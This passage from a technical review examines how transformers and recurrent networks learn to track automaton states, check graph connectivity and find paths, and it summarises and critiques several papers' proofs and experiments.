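Which mechanism a model learned depended mostly on the type of model and its starting weights, and little on its size. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights.

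Li and colleagues also steered which algorithm models learned by training them to output only the parity of a sequence before training them on the full task. Randomly initialised models trained this way learned the parity-associative algorithm. So did Pythia models pretrained on text, which otherwise tended to learn the associative algorithm.

To push models toward the associative algorithm, they generated documents whose only words were the six permutations of three objects. Each document mixed four topics, and each topic favoured some words over others. Predicting the next word in these documents doesn't require composing permutations, yet models trained on this task first always went on to learn the associative algorithm. A second set of topics with different word frequencies had the same effect, while documents of completely random words didn't change the proportion of models that learned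 each algorithm.

The steering results rest on a simpler test than the earlier ones. Li and colleagues classified each model after 10,000 training steps by how its accuracy fell with sequence length, instead of patching and probing every model. They justify this by pointing out that the two kinds of model behave differently early in training. Associative models improve on parity and the full arrangement together, while parity-associative models learn parity for the entire length of 100 before they learn the arrangement.

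Marchetti and colleagues offer a possible reason why parity comes first. In their two-layer network, which learns the components of a group one at a time, each component represents the group's elements as matrices of some size $n$. With the most basic way of encoding the inputs, the network next learns the component with the highest value of

$$\frac{1}{(C\,n)^{(k-1)/2}},$$

where $k$ is the number of elements in the sequence and $C$ is 1 if the component is equivalent to its complex conjugate and 2 otherwise. Parity has $n = 1$, because it represents each permutation by a single number, +1 or −1. For three objects there is one other component to learn, with $n = 2$ and $C = 1$. Parity always scores 1. The other component scores 0.71 for sequences of two permutations and 0.04 for sequences of ten, so the preference for parity grows quickly with length.

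This fits the order in which the parity-associative models learn, but the proof covers only networks without attention and does not explain why other transformers learn parity and arrangement together. The two-layer solution is also limited in practice because its width grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a counter modulo 10, it needs 480 units for five inputs and 28,160 for ten. Over 2,205 training runs on counters of various sizes, the width networks needed grew in line with the formula for the construction's width.

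### Rare counts and missing labels

Liu and colleagues trained transformers to compute parity on strings in which each bit was 1 with probability one half. The transformers' accuracy fell as this probability moved away from one half in the test strings, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, remained perfectly accurate.

Counting explains the difference between the transformers and the LSTM well. About 96% of random 100-bit strings have between 40 and 60 ones, and fewer than one in a million has 75 or more. A network that counts the ones and then looks up whether the count is odd therefore gets almost no training on a count of 80. When Liu and colleagues sorted the test strings by their number of ones, the transformers failed on the counts that were rare in training. An LSTM that flips its state at every 1 doesn't use the count. It only has to handle the four combinations of two states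 and two symbols, and each occurs millions of times in training.

The same mechanism could explain some of the errors on ordinary test sequences, since random sampling occasionally produces a rare count there too. Failures on rare counts do not prove that the transformers count, because other solutions might also fail on unusual strings. But they are some evidence of counting, since they were predicted from the counting construction and the prediction could have turned out wrong.

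Missing labels also hurt transformers more than LSTMs. One experiment revealed each state in the $S_5$ training sequences only with some fixed probability. As the labels became sparser, the transformers increasingly failed to find a good solution, while the LSTM's accuracy held steady. Full labels may help a transformer because they include the answers for short prefixes, which take few rounds of merging. With only a few labels, most of the feedback concerns long sequences. Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits how the permutation models succeeded on short sequences before longer ones.

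Labels that reveal only part of each state caused less trouble. The transformers scored 99.6% when they had to report the location of only one of the five objects, as in tracking a ball under five cups, and 100% when they had to report only whether a walker on a nine-position line was at a wall. The LSTM scored 100% on all tasks of this kind.

The transformers' accuracy on parity and bracket matching dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training, while the LSTM again made no mistakes. One reason is that longer sequences contain position numbers that the network has never seen. Liu and colleagues shifted the positions at random during training so that the network saw all of them, which helped but did not solve the problem. Removing the position information gave similar results. They did get transformers to generalise perfectly by training them to write out the states one at a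 time, which replaces the shortcut with a step-by-step solution.

### Which automata survive longer inputs?

Transformers do generalise to longer inputs on some automata. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for which ones, based on C-RASP, a small programming language. C-RASP programs can only count earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts, though a condition may itself depend on other counts. Earlier work had guaranteed length generalisation for every language that a C-RASP program can recognise, and experiments suggested that transformers fail to generalise on the rest. The paper characterises exactly which regular languages C-RASP programs can recognise and gives a polynomial-time procedure for checking any given one.

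Yang and colleagues open with two very similar languages. Strings in $(ab+bbaa)^*$ consist of the blocks $ab$ and $bbaa$ in any order, and strings in $(ab+aabb)^*$ of the blocks $ab$ and $aabb$. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 150, and accuracy differed sharply between the two languages.

The two automata show why counting works for one language and not for the other. The height is the number of $a$'s so far minus the number of $b$'s. In $(ab+bbaa)^*$, the block $ab$ goes up to height 1 and back to 0, and $bbaa$ goes down to −2 and back to 0. Height −1 is ambiguous because it occurs after the first letter of $bbaa$, when $b$ must follow, and after the third, when $a$ must follow. A program can tell the two cases apart by counting the $b$'s that took the height to −1 and subtracting the $b$'s that took it to −2. The difference is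 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Only $bbaa$ goes below zero, so the rule works for strings of any length.

In $(ab+aabb)^*$, both blocks go above height 0, and the counts from the two blocks get mixed together. For example, $aabba$ and $abaab$ both end at height 1, but the first has just started a new block and can continue with either letter, while the second needs a $b$ to finish a long block. Both strings contain the same steps in a different order: two $a$'s that reach height 1, one $a$ that reaches height 2, one $b$ that returns to height 1 and one $b$ that returns to height 0.

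From either of the two situations at height 1, the letters $ba$ always lead to "just started" and the letters $baab$ always lead to "nearly finished". The two strings therefore store one value or the other, as in the memory-cell problem. A theorem of Yang and colleagues excludes from C-RASP every regular language whose automaton contains such a pair. Transformers should therefore generalise on $(ab+bbaa)^*$ and fail on $(ab+aabb)^*$.

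C-RASP also excludes modular counters, including parity. Krohn and Rhodes build solvable automata from two kinds of parts, so neither kind is in the class on which transformers generalise. This fits the two constructions by Liu and colleagues, which both depend on the sequence length, so weights that work at length 50 may not work at length 100.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 125 regular languages. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed close to perfect far beyond the training length on languages in C-RASP, but usually collapsed soon after that length on the others.

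The design favours generalisation. For each language, Yang and colleagues chose the network size that did best on the longest test strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random initialisations until five were perfect on short strings, and their main figure plots the best one. The failures outside C-RASP are therefore strong evidence, because they occurred despite this selection. The successes inside C-RASP show what training can achieve, but are weaker evidence about a typical run. The networks also had no position information, unlike most language models.

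*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that an idealised transformer can simulate any solvable automaton with one set of weights for all lengths, so a fixed number of layers is not by itself the obstacle. A memory cell takes one layer, and a counter modulo a prime takes eight. The proof assumes that attention is split evenly among the highest-scoring positions and is zero elsewhere, and that numerical precision grows slowly with the length. Real attention gives some weight to every position. The failures could come from that difference, from training, or from both.

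### State tracking in language models

The same paper introduces StateBench, a benchmark that expresses these automata as variable assignments. Each problem gives starting values for several variables and a list of updates, and the model has to find the final values. The benchmark's four difficulty levels correspond to increasingly large classes of automata. In the paper's main training experiment, models with 275 million parameters were trained on problems with 8 to 256 assignments and tested on problems with up to 64,000.

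| Updates | Transformers | Recurrent and hybrid models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a variable's initial value | learn the training lengths, fail on much longer problems | perfect or nearly so at all lengths |
| Overwrite with a new value | learn the training lengths, fail on much longer problems | perfect or nearly so at all lengths |
| Add a number to the current value, modulo $N$ | fail beyond the training lengths | perfect or nearly so at all lengths |
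| Swap two variables | do not fully learn even the training lengths | learn the training lengths, with limited generalisation |

The recurrent models use Gated DeltaNet, a layer that carries a matrix from each position to the next, and the hybrids combine these layers with attention. On swaps, the models did better if their updates could reverse the sign of part of this matrix. Recurrent models with this ability could solve problems about ten times as long as those in training, while those without it failed on any problems longer than the training ones.

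Position information made a similar difference for transformers on the two easiest levels. Transformers without it failed as soon as inputs exceeded the training length. Those with rotary encoding, which marks positions by rotating vectors, did not fail until inputs reached about ten times that length.

The results in the top row of the table are hard to reconcile with the C-RASP theory. Those problems belong to a class that lies entirely inside C-RASP, so transformers without position information should have generalised on them. Part of the conflict may arise because Yang and colleagues kept the best of many networks in their experiments. The tasks also differ, since a StateBench problem can have 16 variables and the model has to find the right one among thousands of irrelevant lines. Membership in C-RASP may therefore indicate which automata a transformer can learn to run at greater lengths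 under good conditions, without guaranteeing that it will do so in a longer and more cluttered task.

The bottom row also contrasts with the success of Liu and colleagues on $S_5$, since repeated swaps can produce any permutation of the variables. They gave their networks the correct state at every step of the training sequences, whereas a StateBench problem gives the values only at the end. Their finding on sparse labels suggests that having only the final values would hurt transformers especially. They also reported the best of 20 runs, and their sequences were shorter than the longest StateBench training problems.

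The paper relates the difficulty of the last two levels to sensitivity, which it measures as the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final answer. The median is 0.08 for the two easier levels and about 0.75 for the two harder ones. Overwriting a value removes earlier mistakes in it, but a mistake in a running sum or a chain of swaps persists to the end. Among the swap problems, models did worse when sensitivity was higher. Starting training with the least sensitive problems barely helped.

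Models trained only on ordinary text did worse than those trained on the task. The paper tested two versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, one a transformer and the other a hybrid. Both did well on constants and scored about 90% on overwriting. On swaps, which had five possible answers, they did no better than chance at any length, even when scored on the best of six wordings of the problem. Models did much better when the variables were "magic numbers" hidden in a text, a format from an existing benchmark, than when the same updates appeared as instructions for a spreadsheet.

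The paper also tested four commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four handled constants and overwriting well. On running sums and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. These are reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the scores do not measure what they can do in a single pass.

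## How does a transformer decide whether two nodes are connected?

An automaton's inputs arrive in order, so a network can combine neighbouring steps, but a graph's edges come in no such order. To decide whether two nodes are connected, a network has to find which edges join up, and the path between the nodes may have more edges than the network has layers. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) work out how far apart two nodes can be for a simplified transformer to detect that they are connected, and which training data lead it to use that ability.

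### Reachability from matrix powers

The adjacency matrix of a graph has one row and one column for each node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Ye and colleagues also put a 1 in every diagonal entry, as if each node had an edge to itself (a self-loop). For a chain of four nodes, 1–2–3–4, this gives

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

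Entry $(i,j)$ of the power $A^k$ counts the walks from $i$ to $j$ that take exactly $k$ steps. Because the self-loops let a walk stay at a node for a step, the entry is positive exactly when $j$ can be reached from $i$ in at most $k$ steps. The first row of each power shows how the set of nodes reachable from node 1 grows with $k$.

| Power | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
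| $A$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $A^2$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $A^3$ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Node 4 is three steps from node 1, so its entry first becomes positive in $A^3$. The 5 in that row is the number of three-step walks from node 1 to node 2, but connectivity depends only on whether an entry is zero.

In a graph with $n$ nodes, a shortest path has at most $n-1$ edges, so $A^{n-1}$ has a positive entry for every connected pair. Repeated squaring gives $A^2$, $A^4$, $A^8$ and so on, and ten squarings cover a thousand nodes. This is the same pairwise merging used for automaton steps, with matrices in place of maps, and it is why a logarithmic number of layers is enough for connectivity.

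### How one layer triples the reach

Ye and colleagues analyse a "Disentangled Transformer", which has one position for each node. The vector at position $i$ starts as two blocks, one that identifies node $i$ and one that is row $i$ of $A$, which lists the nodes within one step. The network has no feedforward part. Each layer appends its attention output to the existing vector instead of adding it. The vectors therefore double in length with every layer, but the results of different layers stay separate and the network is easier to analyse.

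The attention is also simpler than usual. The network replaces negative scores with zero and divides by the number of nodes, without making the weights add up to one:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(h; W) = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h W h^{\top})\, h.$$

Here $h$ contains the vectors of all nodes, one per row, $W$ is the layer's trained weight matrix, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last layer, the network adds up the blocks of each vector. A positive sum at entry $(i,j)$ counts as the answer "connected".

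Suppose every node has a list of the nodes within $m$ steps of it, and $W$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score between two nodes is then positive if their lists share a node. A shared node is at most $m$ steps from each of them, so they are at most $2m$ steps apart. Each node then adds up the lists of all the nodes it attends to, and these lists reach $m$ steps further. Its new list covers $3m$ steps. In matrix form,

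$$(A^m A^m)\,A^m = A^{3m},$$

where the brackets contain the attention scores. The argument needs edges that run both ways. In a directed graph, two nodes might both lead to a third without any path between them.

The lists cover one step at the start, three after one layer, nine after two and 27 after three.

In a chain of ten nodes, the two ends are nine steps apart, so two layers should be just enough. After the first layer, node 1's list contains nodes 1 to 4, and node 7's contains nodes 4 to 10. Both lists contain node 4, so in the second layer node 1 attends to node 7 and gets node 10 from node 7's list.

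A chain of eleven nodes is too long, and the network wrongly classifies its two ends as unconnected. After the first layer, only nodes 8 to 11 have node 11 on their lists. The list of node 8 starts at node 5, and the lists of nodes 9 to 11 start later, so none of them overlaps with the list of node 1, which ends at node 4. The second layer therefore can't connect the two ends.

### Where the reach ends

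With identity matrices in all $L$ layers, a Disentangled Transformer is correct on every graph of diameter at most $3^L$.

Ye and colleagues also prove a matching limit. Any network whose weights are all nonnegative fails on some graph of diameter $3^L + 1$. They call $3^L$ the network's capacity.

The proof has two cases. In the first, some layer gives a positive score to two nodes in different components (a component is a set of nodes connected to one another and to nothing else). Nothing in the network is negative, so later layers can't cancel this score, and the network outputs a connection that doesn't exist. Only a few nodes are needed to cause this error, so enough remain to form a chain beside them that brings the diameter to $3^L + 1$. In the second case, no layer gives a positive score to nodes in different components. Two nodes can then interact only if their lists overlap, so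 each layer at most triples the reach, and the network misses the connection between two nodes $3^L + 1$ steps apart.

The first case depends on the assumption about weights. Without it, a network could use negative weights to subtract false connections, so the theorem does not rule out that such a network could detect connections over longer distances.

Ye and colleagues allowed negative weights in training, and their networks still became unreliable beyond the predicted distance. A two-layer Disentangled Transformer trained on graphs with 24 nodes was more than 99% accurate on pairs up to nine steps apart, and a three-layer one trained on 64 nodes was equally accurate up to 27 steps. Neither was reliable at longer distances. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of nine steps, though by a looser criterion of 95% accuracy. Networks might also fail at long distances because random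 graphs provide few examples of them, but that would not by itself put the limits at nine and 27. A network that only doubled its reach with each layer would have limits of four and eight.

### Shared neighbours or high degrees

The capacity theorem doesn't imply that training finds the matrix-power solution. Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs, in which each pair of nodes had an edge with probability 0.08. They trained each network on a billion graphs, used once each, out of more than $10^{57}$ possible graphs. The network then had to fill in the complete table of which nodes are connected, and an answer counted as correct only if all 400 entries were right.

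The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs, but their accuracy was close to zero on two separate chains of ten nodes and on two separate cliques of ten nodes (groups in which every node has an edge to every other). Both tests are within the networks' capacity, since the chains have diameter 9 and the cliques have diameter 1. Neither an extensive search over training settings nor more layers helped.

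These failures may be less complete than the scores make them look, because one wrong entry out of 400 fails a graph. The tests are also narrow. All graphs made of two ten-node chains have the same shape and differ only in how the nodes are numbered, so a network that ignored the numbering would score either 0% or 100%. Still, a network that computed matrix powers correctly would have passed both tests.

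To find out what the networks do instead, Ye and colleagues use a symmetry of the task. Renumbering the nodes of a graph should renumber the answers and change nothing else. They prove that if every layer of a Disentangled Transformer with nonnegative weights has this symmetry, then each block of its weight matrix has the form

$$a\,I + b\,J,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $J$ is a matrix filled with ones, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers.

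With the $I$ term, the score of two nodes is the number of nodes that their lists share, which is the first step of the matrix-power method. With the $J$ term, it is the product of the lengths of their lists. In the first layer, the length of a node's list is its degree (its number of edges) plus one for the self-loop, so any two nodes that both have many edges get a high score. Ye and colleagues call the $I$ term the algorithmic channel and the $J$ term the heuristic channel.

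| Pair of nodes | Shared nodes ($I$) | Product of list lengths ($J$) |
|---|---|---|
| Same clique of ten | 10 | 100 |
| Different cliques of ten | 0 | 100 |
| Neighbours inside a chain | 2 | 9 |
| Interior nodes of different chains | 0 | 9 |

The heuristic works fairly well on random graphs because nodes with many edges tend to belong to the same large component, while a node without edges is connected to nothing. In the cliques and chains, a node's degree doesn't indicate which other nodes it is connected to. A network that relies on degree will either wrongly predict that the two cliques are connected or miss connections within them.

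This is a statistical shortcut, but the network also has room for an exact method and can use both at once. Ye and colleagues trained one-layer Disentangled Transformers without forcing the symmetry, and the weights still came close to the form $aI + bJ$, with both terms present. Networks with two and three layers did the same. This evidence is unusually direct because we can read from the weights how much of each method the network uses. The evidence is weaker for standard transformers. They respond almost symmetrically to renumbering and fail in the way we would expect from the heuristic, but Ye and colleagues don't split these models' weights into the two channels.

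### Why distant pairs strengthen the heuristic

Whether training strengthens or weakens the heuristic channel depends on the sign of

$$\sum_{\text{unconnected } (i,j)} D_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{\text{connected } (i,j)} \frac{1 - q_{ij}}{q_{ij}}\, D_{ij},$$

averaged over the training graphs. Here $q_{ij}$ is the probability that the network currently gives to "connected", and $D_{ij}$ is the amount by which a slightly stronger heuristic channel would raise the score of the pair. If the result is positive, training weakens the channel. If it is negative, training strengthens it.

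The first sum penalizes false connections, and the second rewards raising the scores of connected pairs. The reward is much larger for connected pairs the network still gets wrong. A connected pair with $q_{ij} = 0.99$ has a weight of about 0.01, while one with $q_{ij} = 0.01$ has a weight of 99.

Early in training, the network underestimates nearly all connected pairs, so the reward is large and both channels grow. In the one-layer experiment, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, the outcome depends on the graphs.

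If a graph is within the model's capacity, the algorithmic channel can learn all its connected pairs, and training then reinforces the heuristic less. If the graph also has several components, the heuristic keeps predicting false connections between them, and the penalty for these errors weakens the heuristic.

A connected graph beyond the model's capacity has the opposite effect. The algorithmic channel gives the graph's most distant pairs of nodes a score of zero, however long training lasts. Only the heuristic can raise those scores, and it incurs no penalty for doing so because the graph has no unconnected pairs.

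The paper's title says that transformers "provably learn" the algorithm, but the proof assumes that the penalty outweighs the reward at the end of training. Under that assumption, the heuristic channel must be zero. Restricting the training graphs makes the assumption more plausible but does not guarantee it. The last step of the proof also shows only that a network without the heuristic reports no connections beyond capacity, not that it finds all the connections within capacity. Whether training produces a network that does has to be tested by experiment.

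### Changing the training graphs

The analysis suggests a simple remedy, leaving out training graphs whose diameter exceeds the model's capacity. Ye and colleagues call this the data lever and tried it on both kinds of network.

| Network | Training graphs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2 layers, 20 nodes | all random graphs | almost perfect on new random graphs, near zero on two chains and two cliques |
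| Standard, 2 layers, 20 nodes | diameter at most 9 | generalises to two chains, and does better on two cliques |
| Disentangled, 1 layer, 8 nodes | all random graphs | mixture of both channels |
| Disentangled, 1 layer, 8 nodes | diameter at most 3 | algorithmic channel makes up nearly 100% of the squared weights |

Ye and colleagues plot the restricted standard transformers' accuracy during training but do not state final percentages. The networks differ only in their training graphs, so the comparison still shows that the two-layer architecture can learn a solution that works on the chains, and that the long graphs prevented it from doing so.

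Few graphs had a large enough diameter to be removed. With 20 nodes and an edge probability of 0.08, the expected number of shortest paths with ten edges is below 0.18 per graph, so fewer than 18% of the graphs can have a diameter above 9. The paper summarises its theory as saying that the more common kind of pair determines what the network learns, but short distances were far more common here and the heuristic still spoiled the solution. The gradient formula explains this better, because a few badly missed pairs can contribute more to the gradient than many pairs that the network already gets right.

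The networks still worked when their training data included some long graphs. Ye and colleagues mixed varying proportions of long graphs back into the training data of a Disentangled Transformer. Its accuracy on two chains stayed perfect as long as the algorithmic channel made up more than roughly 90% of the squared weights.

Removing too many graphs from the training data also hurt performance. Ye and colleagues trained one-layer networks, which have capacity 3, on graphs of diameter at most 2, 3 or 4, then tested them on pairs of chains of length 2 and 3. A limit of 3 gave the best balance. With a limit of 4, the networks struggled on both lengths. With a limit of 2, they solved length 2 but not length 3, which Ye and colleagues interpret as a failure to generalise to longer distances. This interpretation only makes sense if "length" counts edges, because a chain of three nodes has diameter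 2 and would be within the training limit.

The theory does not explain why, as Ye and colleagues report, none of their deeper standard transformers generalised. A third layer raises the capacity to 27, and a graph with 20 nodes has a diameter of at most 19, so no graph exceeds a three-layer network's capacity. Under the theory, training should then suppress the heuristic. Ye and colleagues point out that networks also need training graphs at their capacity, which these networks can't have had. But this may not explain the failure, because the test chains have a diameter of only 9, and random graphs of that diameter do occur in a training set of a billion. Either the one-layer result does not carry over to deeper networks in this simple way, or standard transformers have other heuristics that the two-channel analysis leaves out.

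The training distribution matters for other tasks too. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues found in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* that, if the training distribution is right, a transformer can learn to search a graph by merging sets of reachable nodes.

### Grids and chains stored in the weights

Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, also found that separate chains are difficult, but on a different task. They trained each network on a single directed graph without showing it the edges. Given two nodes, the network had to answer whether a path leads from the first to the second. It had to learn the graph from the answers to other pairs, much as a language model might learn what causes what from scattered statements.

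The four-layer networks were nearly perfect on unseen pairs of nodes from a two-dimensional grid of 100 nodes, where edges run only in the direction of increasing coordinates. When the 100 nodes formed ten separate chains, the networks learned the training pairs but reached only about 80% accuracy on new ones. Larger networks did better on the grid but not on the chains.

Roy and Saparov attribute the difference to how easily a network can place the nodes in a low-dimensional space. In a grid, a path leads from one node to another exactly when none of the coordinates decreases. For example, there is a path from (1, 2) to (3, 2) but not to (2, 1). A network that has learned the coordinates can check for a path of any length by subtracting them and looking at the signs, which is an exact computational shortcut on that grid. Accuracy fell as the number of dimensions rose, which fits this explanation.

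The paper argues that chains have no such placement in one dimension. With the chains A→B→C and D→E→F, a single line must put either A before D or D before A, so the network would infer a path between them that does not exist.

Two dimensions are enough, however. The following coordinates give the right answer for every pair.

| Node | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
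| Second coordinate | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both coordinates increase along a chain, while a move from one chain to the other always increases one coordinate and decreases the other. The same method works for any number of chains. Separate chains are therefore two-dimensional grid graphs by Roy and Saparov's definition, so the number of dimensions can't explain why they are harder than a two-dimensional grid. This particular placement might still be harder for a transformer to learn.

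Their results with larger graphs suggest another reason. They kept the number of chains at ten and made the chains longer.

| Nodes | Nodes per chain | Connected pairs | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 100 | about 60% |
| 100 | 10 | 450 | about 80% |
| 200 | 20 | 1,900 | close to 100% |
| 400 | 40 | 7,800 | close to 100% |
| 800 | 80 | 31,600 | close to 100% |

Transformers learn separate chains if the chains are long enough. Roy and Saparov attribute this to the larger number of connected pairs to train on. With five chains of 20 nodes, the networks also came close to 100% accuracy, although the graph had only 100 nodes. The 100-node grid has 2,925 connected pairs, more than six times as many as ten chains with the same total number of nodes, so the difference in results between grids and chains may partly reflect the amount of useful training data.

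Roy and Saparov's choice of test pairs also put the smallest graph at a disadvantage. With 50 nodes, only 60 connected pairs are more than one step apart, and the test set included either 20 or 40 of them (the paper's pseudocode and text give different numbers). At least two thirds of all test pairs were unconnected, so a network that always answered "no" would have scored above 60%.

The amount of data also does not fully explain the results. A five-dimensional grid with 100 nodes has 1,418 connected pairs, while the five chains have 950. The networks had little trouble with the five chains, but did clearly worse on the grid than on a single chain. The number of dimensions therefore seems to matter for grids, though it does not explain why chains are difficult.

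### Do the two accounts agree?

The two papers report opposite effects of chain length, but they give their networks different inputs. Ye and colleagues find that longer chains are harder and eventually impossible for a network of fixed depth. Their limit of $3^L$ applies to networks that receive the whole graph as input and combine the lists of many nodes. Roy and Saparov, who find that longer chains are easier, give their networks only two nodes, so the input contains no intermediate nodes to attend to. If these networks compare stored coordinates, the depth they need does not depend on the length of the path.

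Separate components help training in Ye and colleagues' experiments because they expose where the degree heuristic wrongly connects nodes. In Roy and Saparov's experiments, however, dividing a fixed number of nodes among more separate chains leaves fewer connected pairs to learn from.

The accounts are therefore compatible, but neither supports the other's mechanism. Roy and Saparov base their claim about coordinates on which graphs the networks learn, and they do not look for coordinates in the activations. Their networks might have learned something else that gives the same answers, such as one number for each node's chain and another for its place in the chain. A probe for grid coordinates, or a test that swaps the stored vectors of two nodes, could help distinguish these possibilities. In either case, what the networks store describes only one graph, so they would have to learn a new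 graph from scratch. A network that computes matrix powers can apply the same weights to any graph within its capacity.

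## How does a transformer find a path in a single pass?

A network gives a single answer when deciding whether two nodes are connected, but it writes out a path one node at a time, making a new pass through its layers for each. At a fork, the right next node can depend on edges many steps away, which the network has to take into account within one pass. Two groups of researchers have worked out how small transformers do this. One network mostly works backward from the goal, while others merge sets of reachable nodes.

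### Climbing back from the goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer trained to find paths in binary trees, in which every node has at most two children. Each tree has 16 nodes, and the goal is a randomly chosen leaf (a node without children). The input lists the tree's edges, then the goal, then the root. The model has to write the only path from the root to the goal.

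The model has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. The paper's formula gives about $2 \times 10^{20}$ possible trees with labelled nodes, so the model can't have memorised them.

In one of the paper's example trees, the root is node 9 and the goal is node 11. Two branches leave the root:

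- 9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11
- 9 → 7 → 8 → 14 → 4 → 3 → 2

The model's only real choice is the first one, between nodes 1 and 7, which it has to make when the goal is nine edges away.

Each edge appears in the input as two tokens, its source and then its target. The first layer's attention head copies the source into the target's position, so that this position describes the whole edge. It also copies the goal into the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Brinkmann and colleagues confirmed both steps with linear probes, which they scored by F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false answers and is at most 1. The probes' score for reading the edge at the target's position rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. Their score for reading the goal at the positions where the model writes the path rose from 0.03 to 1.00. The score for reading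 the edge at the source's position rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, because a position in this model cannot attend to later ones and the target comes after the source.

In the later layers, the heads are what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads. At the last position, each one attends to the edge whose target is the most recently found node and copies that edge's source. A node in a tree has at most one parent, so at most one edge matches.

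| Layer | Node copied to the last position | Edges above the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 (the goal) | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 |

This method, backward chaining, starts at the goal and moves back one edge at a time. With $L$ layers it covers at most $L-1$ edges, because the first layer only prepares for the search. If the search reaches the current node, the node it found just before that is the next step on the path. In this example, the search stops at node 15, four edges short of the root.

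If this account is right, the output of the head in layer $\ell$ should depend only on which node lies $\ell-1$ edges above the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with causal scrubbing, replacing each head's output with its output on a different tree that has the same node in that position. When the goal was at most five edges away, the model kept close to 100% of its performance. On longer paths, the replacement still did little harm in the first four layers, but in the last two it made the model confidently wrong. The heads in those two layers must therefore do something other than climb the tree when the goal is far away.

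### When the goal is too far away

While the last position climbs from the goal, other positions, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, climb from other nodes. These are commas and other tokens that never held useful information or whose information the model has already copied elsewhere.

The registers come before the goal in the input, so their starting nodes can't depend on it. The starting nodes depend mostly on the registers' positions. For example, the register at position 36 starts at node 6 in most trees, but it starts elsewhere if node 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the list.

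After four layers, a register can have climbed three edges. In the example tree, the last position then holds nodes 11, 10, 12 and 6. Suppose one register started at node 6 and holds 6, 0, 15 and 13, and another started at node 13 and holds 13, 5, 1 and 9. Each stretch begins where the previous one ends, so the last two layers could join them into the complete path of nine edges. The model could then output node 1, the right choice.

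Brinkmann and colleagues have two pieces of evidence that registers work like this. They used the attention patterns to work out which stretch each register should contain, and a probe recovered these stretches from the activations after layer 4 with an F1 score of about 0.93. They also patched the registers at that point with activations from other trees. This didn't affect the prediction when the goal was up to four edges away and had very little effect at five, but the effect was significant beyond that. The registers therefore matter at the distances that backward chaining from the goal can't cover.

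The patched model kept some of its ability on long paths, and Brinkmann and colleagues found a second fallback that explains part of it. The heads in the last two layers attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the score of its target as the next prediction and raises the score of its source. Nodes already on the path also get a lower score. For the remaining nodes, the effects add up roughly as follows.

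| Node | Lowered as a target | Raised as a source | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child of the current node, with children of its own | no | yes | up |
| Child of the current node, leaf | no | no | unchanged |
| Leaf elsewhere | yes | no | down |
| Any other node | yes | yes | about unchanged |

The model therefore prefers children that are not leaves. Probes trained to read the current node's children had an F1 score of 0 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6, which is consistent with this timing.

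This rule is a statistical shortcut. A path of nine edges uses ten of the tree's 16 nodes, which leaves only six for side branches, so a wrong turn on a long path often leads straight to a leaf. In a larger tree, side branches could be longer and the rule would help less. Even in the example above, it can't distinguish between nodes 1 and 7, because both have children.

To account for these fallbacks, Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the causal scrubbing but left unchanged what the last two heads took from the registers and from the edges' target positions. The model kept most of its performance at all path lengths, which supports the overall division of labour. But because the scrubbing left the fallbacks themselves unchanged, it barely tests how accurately Brinkmann and colleagues described them.

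The analysis covers one model and one input order. The model was trained on shuffled edge lists, but the analyzed examples list the edges from the leaves up to the root. Brinkmann and colleagues report preliminary signs that the model works in much the same way on other orders, using different registers. The model was also unusually easy to interpret, with one attention head per layer and separate tokens for a node as source and as target. They leave open whether large language models use similar mechanisms.

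### Graphs that require looking ahead

Backward chaining is simple in a tree because each node has at most one parent. Saparov and colleagues trained transformers on directed acyclic graphs, in which a node can have several parents but no path returns to its starting point. The model receives a start node, a goal node and the graph's edges in random order, and must predict the next node on a path from the start to the goal.

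They measure the difficulty of a problem by its lookahead, the number of steps a model must examine ahead before it can choose the correct next node. If $P$ is the path to the goal and $S_1, S_2, \ldots$ are the other paths from the start, which share no later node with $P$, the lookahead is

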